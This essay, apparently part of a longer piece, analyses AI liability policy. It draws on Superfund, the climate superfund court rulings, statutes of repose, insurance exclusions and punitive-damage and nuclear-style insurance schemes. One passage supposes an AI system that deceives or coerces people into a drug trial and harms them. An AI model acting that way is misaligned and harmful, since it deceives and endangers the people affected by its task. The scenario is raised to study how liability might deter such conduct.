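Kevin Frazier's 2024 proposal for an AI Superfund follows Vermont's climate law. He would bill developers for cyberattacks and charge large employers for the public cost of unemployment if they replace workers with AI too quickly. In Tech Policy Press, he suggests that dividing the cost among developers may be easier than people think, because a handful of companies make the most advanced and popular models. This helps identify who might pay, but a model's popularity is poor evidence that criminals used it in a particular attack. He also warns that courts will have to decide whether Vermont's law is *ex post facto* or violates due process, and advises legislators to watch what happens there.

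Vermont passed its climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York followed that December. New York sought $75 billion from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. The companies would owe the money for past emissions, and the state would spend it on the present and future costs of adapting to climate change.

Two federal courts have now struck down the New York law, for a reason that Frazier did not discuss. Brenda Sannes, the chief federal trial judge in northern New York, ruled in *West Virginia v. James* on August 31, 2026, that federal law preempted the law. Federal courts have treated pollution that crosses state lines as a federal matter for more than a century. An appeals court applied this principle in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021) to stop the city from suing oil companies for climate damage, and Sannes saw no real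 difference between that lawsuit and the statute. She also held that New York could not charge foreign producers, because that would intrude on foreign policy.

New York had argued that a charge for past emissions does not regulate anything, since it cannot change what companies have already done. Sannes rejected this because, under precedent, an order to pay compensation is a way of governing conduct even when the harm is in the past. Both sides had submitted statements from economists about whether the law would affect future production, but she found she did not need them.

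Sannes did not decide whether retroactive liability was unfair to the companies. In their *Amended Complaint West Virginia v James* (2026), the states suing New York had objected to "retroactive fines" for lawful conduct. The business groups had claimed violations of due process and a taking of property, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *West Virginia v. James*. Sannes did not consider those claims once she had found that federal law preempted the statute.

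A second judge, Kevin Castel, struck down the law on September 23 in a case the federal government brought. He too relied on the Clean Air Act and foreign affairs, and dismissed the government's other claims without deciding them, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. New York appealed both rulings on October 23.

Vermont faces similar claims, including denial of due process and taking of property, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the case was still pending on September 3. Vermont is in the same federal appeals circuit as New York, so *City of New York* also binds the judge in the Vermont case.

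The Supreme Court may change that precedent. On October 5 it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which a Colorado city and county are suing oil companies under state law. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, but Ford (2026) considered the outcome open in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. If Boulder wins, the New York rulings may be overturned, and judges might then have to decide whether the state can charge companies for twenty-five years of lawful emissions.

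An AI version of these laws would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, and state courts have always handled injuries from defective products. But a federal AI statute could override it. If Congress put a federal agency in charge of frontier models and excluded the states, Sannes's reasoning suggests that a state could not avoid that exclusion by charging only for old releases. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

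### Profit, notice and deterrence

The simplest argument for retroactive liability is that somebody has to pay. James Boyd and Howard Kunreuther state the choice in the title of their 1997 article, *Retroactive Liability or the Public Purse?* In the NEPACCO case, the appeals court thought it rational for Congress to charge those who "created and profited from the sites". Salibra quotes this phrase and replies that a company that paid the going rate for safe disposal did not profit from the disposal firm's failure. Spence is similarly concerned about people who gained nothing from a polluted site, and thinks EPA risks losing in court if it pursues them.

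The profit argument applies better to some AI companies than to others. A company that sells access to a model earns money each time someone uses it. A company that published a model's weights free of charge in 2024 may have earned little from them directly but, unlike the first company, it cannot withdraw the model.

Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that companies have less reason to prepare for a change in the law if they expect the government to exempt whatever they have already done. He treated a possible change in the law as one of the many uncertainties companies face when they make decisions.

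Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion in damage, which makes an expected loss of $50 million. A $10 million safeguard would remove the risk. No law yet makes the developer pay, but it believes there is some probability *p* that a later law will do so, and that the law will cover existing models. Leaving aside any other reasons to be careful, buying the safeguard makes financial sense if

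*p* × $50 million > $10 million

so *p* must be greater than 20 percent. If the developer is sure that any new law will exempt existing models, *p* is zero and it saves the $10 million. It also has a reason to release the model quickly, before the law takes effect.

This works only if the developer was thinking about future liability at the time. A factory manager in 1965 probably put *p* close to zero, so Superfund probably did little to make him careful. AI developers have had much more warning, but they may not know which harms a future law will cover or how courts will divide responsibility for them. A developer that fears the worst may hold back a useful model, a concern Ramakrishnan raises about strict liability generally. Kaplow expects companies to insure against changes in the law as they do against other risks. Superfund is a discouraging precedent, because insurers spent so much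 arguing over whether old policies covered the cleanup.

A law passed in 2027 can't change a decision a developer made in 2024, as opponents point out, but it can affect what the developer does next. If the model is on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses it or shut it down before anyone is hurt. If the weights are public, the developer can warn likely targets and help them defend themselves, but copies of the model will remain in circulation.

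## Harm that surfaces years later and companies that cannot pay

Some of those copies may still be running in 2035. If one causes a disaster then, the victims may find that the deadline for suing has passed, that nobody kept the records they need, or that the developer went bankrupt years earlier. People harmed by old chemical waste have faced the same problems for decades.

### When the clock starts

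A statute of limitations usually gives an injured person a few years to sue, counted from the injury or from the day they discovered it. A statute of repose bars lawsuits a fixed number of years after the defendant's last act, even if nobody has been hurt yet. If a chemical takes twenty years to cause cancer, a ten-year statute of repose ends the right to sue before the tumour appears.

In 1986 Congress added section 309 to Superfund to help people who sue over hazardous waste under state law. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the time limit for suing now cannot start until the victim knew, or reasonably should have known, that the substance caused the harm. The state still decides how many years the victim then has. The change applies to suits filed after December 11, 1980.

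It was unclear whether section 309 also overrode statutes of repose. CTS Corporation ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the land in 1987, promising that it was environmentally sound. People living on and near the site said they learned from EPA in 2009 that their well water was contaminated. They sued in 2011, but North Carolina's statute of repose barred suits filed more than ten years after the defendant's last act, and the sale had been 24 years earlier.

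The residents lost seven to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). Section 309 refers to statutes of limitations but not statutes of repose. The study group that Congress set up in 1980 had recommended that states start their limitation periods at discovery and also repeal their statutes of repose, and the majority took this as evidence that Congress knew the two were different. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the ruling gives polluters a reason to hide contamination until the ten years are up.

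*Statutes of Repose Unaffected by CERCLA Requirement* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2014) says that few states have a statute of repose that would bar such a suit, and North Carolina soon exempted groundwater contamination from its statute (Barclay, 2015). But the ruling also threatened the claims of Marines and their families who had lived with contaminated water at Camp Lejeune (Legal Planet, 2014). Congress gave them a right to sue in 2022.

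### The deadlines in the AI bills

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would give a claimant four years to sue after discovering, or having reason to discover, both the harm and its cause. The ARCH Act allows six years from discovery of "the injury" and doesn't mention the cause.

The four-year period could therefore end later. If hackers wrecked a city's water pumps in 2028 and investigators could not identify the AI model used until 2035, the city could sue under the AI LEAD Act until 2039. Under the ARCH Act, its time to sue would probably run out in 2034, unless a judge decided that discovering an injury includes discovering who caused it.

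Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable only for catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. This cut-off resembles a statute of repose because the time runs from the developer's act, but it depends on when the harm occurs rather than when the victim sues.

| Rule | When the time starts | How long |
|---|---|---|
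| Superfund section 309 | When the victim knew or should have known the cause | Set by the state |
| North Carolina's statute of repose in *CTS* | The defendant's last act | 10 years to sue |
| AI LEAD Act | Discovery of the harm and its cause | 4 years to sue |
| ARCH Act, general rule | Discovery of the injury | 6 years to sue |
| ARCH Act, published weights | Release of the weights | 5 years for the harm to occur |

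The bill's five-year cut-off does not cover models that developers keep on their own servers, which gives developers another reason to publish weights. If an old model adds little to what an attacker can do, its developer can argue even without the cut-off that the model made no difference to the attack. This weakens one defence of the cut-off, which is that stronger models will probably be available after five years and make old ones less useful to attackers.

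The ARCH Act is also a poor fit for slow harm because it adds up deaths and property damage over only 12 months. A model that contributed to 60 deaths a year for a decade would never reach the 100-death threshold.

### Which AI harms are slow?

Most of the disasters in the AI liability proposals are sudden. If an AI agent blows up a chemical plant, people know about it that day. A cyberattack on a power grid is just as obvious, but it may take years to establish which model the attackers used.

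Other AI harms look more like pollution. A drug an AI system helped design might cause cancer twenty years later. AI-written code could contain a flaw that sits in a hospital's records system for six years before a criminal finds it. Someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejected may never learn that a model was involved. For harms like these, starting the deadline for suing when the victim discovers the cause helps more than adding a few years to it. Even then, Weil doubts that lawsuits can do much about harms with long and complicated chains of causes, such as misinformation and election interference.

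Courts justify deadlines for lawsuits partly on the grounds that evidence deteriorates. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that CERCLA Does Not Preempt State Statutes* (2014) quotes the justices' concern about old claims that reach court after evidence has been lost, memories have faded and witnesses have disappeared. Superfund avoids some of this difficulty because the waste is still in the ground and the government can test it. A developer that keeps a model's weights and logs has even better evidence, because an expert can run the model again and compare the results with what it did at the time. The ARCH Act doesn't require developers to keep either. Published weights will probably survive somewhere, but without any record of who used them.

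### Companies with too little to lose

Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. The threat of those damages gives such a company less reason to be careful.

A company can also arrange to have too few assets to pay damages. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, compared growth in the number of small corporations across American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of long-term danger. The number grew faster in the more hazardous industries, and the paper estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20 percent. The data end in the year Congress passed Superfund, so the result concerns ordinary injury claims, not cleanup bills. Other differences between the industries may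 also explain part of the growth.

The Superfund case *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provided a cleaner test. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a parent company is not liable as an operator merely because it controls a subsidiary that owns a polluted plant. The parent is liable only if it helped run the plant or a court finds grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies. Some federal appeals courts had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

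In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared toxic emissions from the two groups of plants before and after the ruling. They found that emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parent companies had gained protection. Those plants had invested less in pollution control and did not seem to be producing more. This is stronger evidence than Ringleb and Wiggins had, because the companies did not choose which courts had been strict before 1998.

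Training a frontier model costs far too much for a typical shell company, but a large developer could still put a risky release into a subsidiary with few assets. The ARCH Act covers a parent that has day-to-day managerial authority over the training, testing or release of models, but excludes passive investors and lenders. A parent that funded the work but left its management to the subsidiary might therefore escape liability, much as it could after *Bestfoods*.

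Even a rich developer could not pay for the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines one with assets of $5 billion whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. Under strict liability it can lose at most its $5 billion, so its expected cost is the price of the programme plus $5 billion times the remaining chance of disaster. The expected cost to society is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion.

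| Price of programme | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company does best with the cheapest programme, although society does best with the most expensive one.

Ramakrishnan again prefers negligence liability, because it gives a careful company a better chance in court and gives its lawyers an argument when they ask for more testing. He is right, but with his numbers the effect is limited. If the $50 million programme were certain to satisfy a jury, the company would buy it, since paying $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million. It would never pay $200 million for the same protection, so if juries insisted on the $200 million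 programme, the company would do best to go back to the $10 million one and risk bankruptcy.

### What insurers did about pollution and AI

Insurance can pay for harm when the company can't, if an insurer is willing to cover the risk. In the 1960s, ordinary American business policies generally covered pollution damage that the company had neither expected nor intended. In the early 1970s, insurers narrowed this coverage to releases that were "sudden and accidental". Courts disagreed about whether "sudden" meant quick or just unexpected, and some companies collected for leaks that had gone on for years. In the mid-1980s, as Superfund bills arrived, insurers adopted a much broader exclusion, known as the absolute pollution exclusion. Companies that wanted pollution coverage then had to buy it separately.

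The new wording did not apply to policies insurers had already sold. A company with a cleanup bill in 1990 could still claim on a policy from 1965, and those old policies led to many of the disputes behind the high legal costs RAND found.

Insurers are acting earlier on AI than they did on pollution. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands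 of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake.

Unlike the pollution exclusions, which followed years of claims, the AI exclusions come before any comparable losses. Excluding AI early protects insurers from repeating the fights over old policies, but it may leave a victim whose injury surfaces years later with no old policy to claim on.

### Paying for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes requiring anyone who trains or deploys an advanced system to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with the system's dangerous capabilities. A developer whose leaders dismissed the risk would still have to find an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford, and could not go ahead if every insurer refused.

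But insurers cannot cover everything. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil estimates that the largest policies now available cover about $10 billion. For risks too large to insure, he would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the company would also pay for the larger risk it took.

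His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. In the interview he supposes a one-in-10,000 chance that a system would have killed a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is

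$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing this sum among the people who sue:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

Here *S* is one patient's punitive damages and *N* is the $1 billion. *C*ₚ is that patient's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the company should have expected when it deployed the system. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the large risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the large risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the large risk by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

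Suppose that the trial injures 200 patients, each with $500,000 in losses, and that such an incident was certain to happen. *C*ₜ is then $100 million. If the last fraction is 1, each patient receives 0.5 percent of the $1 billion, or $5 million, in addition to the $500,000.

If the incident had only a 10 percent chance of happening, *C*ₜ would fall to $10 million and the punitive damages for all 200 patients would rise to $10 billion, because the company would pay only one time in ten. With a 1 percent chance, they would reach $100 billion, which the company probably could not pay. The scheme therefore depends on small incidents being much more common than catastrophes, as Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. That loss is $10 billion today, so they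 could just cover a million deaths. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the limit is ten times that loss, or about 10,000 deaths.

The plan would also require a change in the law. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to remove that requirement. He was still promoting the plan in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on it.

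The most awkward objection is that a company might work hard to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its system never to deceive trial volunteers but leave untouched whatever would make the system dangerous with more power. Weil accepts that this is a real problem, but replies that the company would gain little from doing this under the formula. If it halves the small harms but leaves the large risk as it was, its expected compensation falls by half, but *N* stays at $1 billion and each remaining victim receives twice as much. The company also pays more for injuries that are closely tied to the large risk, so it has most reason to prevent those.

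Weil concedes that this stops working once the company eliminates the small incidents altogether. Then nobody sues, and the company pays nothing for a risk it has not reduced. The reply also relies on juries being able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil says that rough estimates would be enough if they were not consistently too high or too low, and that compulsory insurance would still restrain companies that expected few small incidents. If such incidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release.

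### One payer, with a limit

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance against accidents and limits their liability. Trout would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to a cap.

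Making a single company liable is close to the opposite of Superfund's joint and several liability. It eliminates contribution suits, and insurers know which company's conduct to examine. The disadvantage is that another company that disconnected a safety override would owe nothing for the explosion that followed.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because its cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose. If the law sets the cap well above the developer's assets and requires insurance up to that level, more money is at stake than the developer's assets alone. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

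Finding that much insurance would be difficult. The whole American nuclear industry has about $16 billion available for an accident, including money that operators would have to contribute afterwards. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity and would have the government cover the risks they cannot take on.

He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. With few past disasters from which to calculate risk, they would have to study how accidents might happen and inspect their customers, as nuclear insurers do. The nuclear industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive removed by taking warnings that had been ignored to the board. But nobody knows as much about making frontier AI safe as nuclear inspectors know about reactors, so an insurer's AI inspectors would at first have much less to check.

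The policy would also need to cover harm that a release causes after the policy ends. Insurers of the 1960s ended up paying for Superfund cleanups because their policies covered damage that occurred during the policy period, whenever the claim arrived. If a developer released model weights in 2027 and stopped paying premiums in 2030, a policy with that wording would not cover an attack in 2035 that used those weights.
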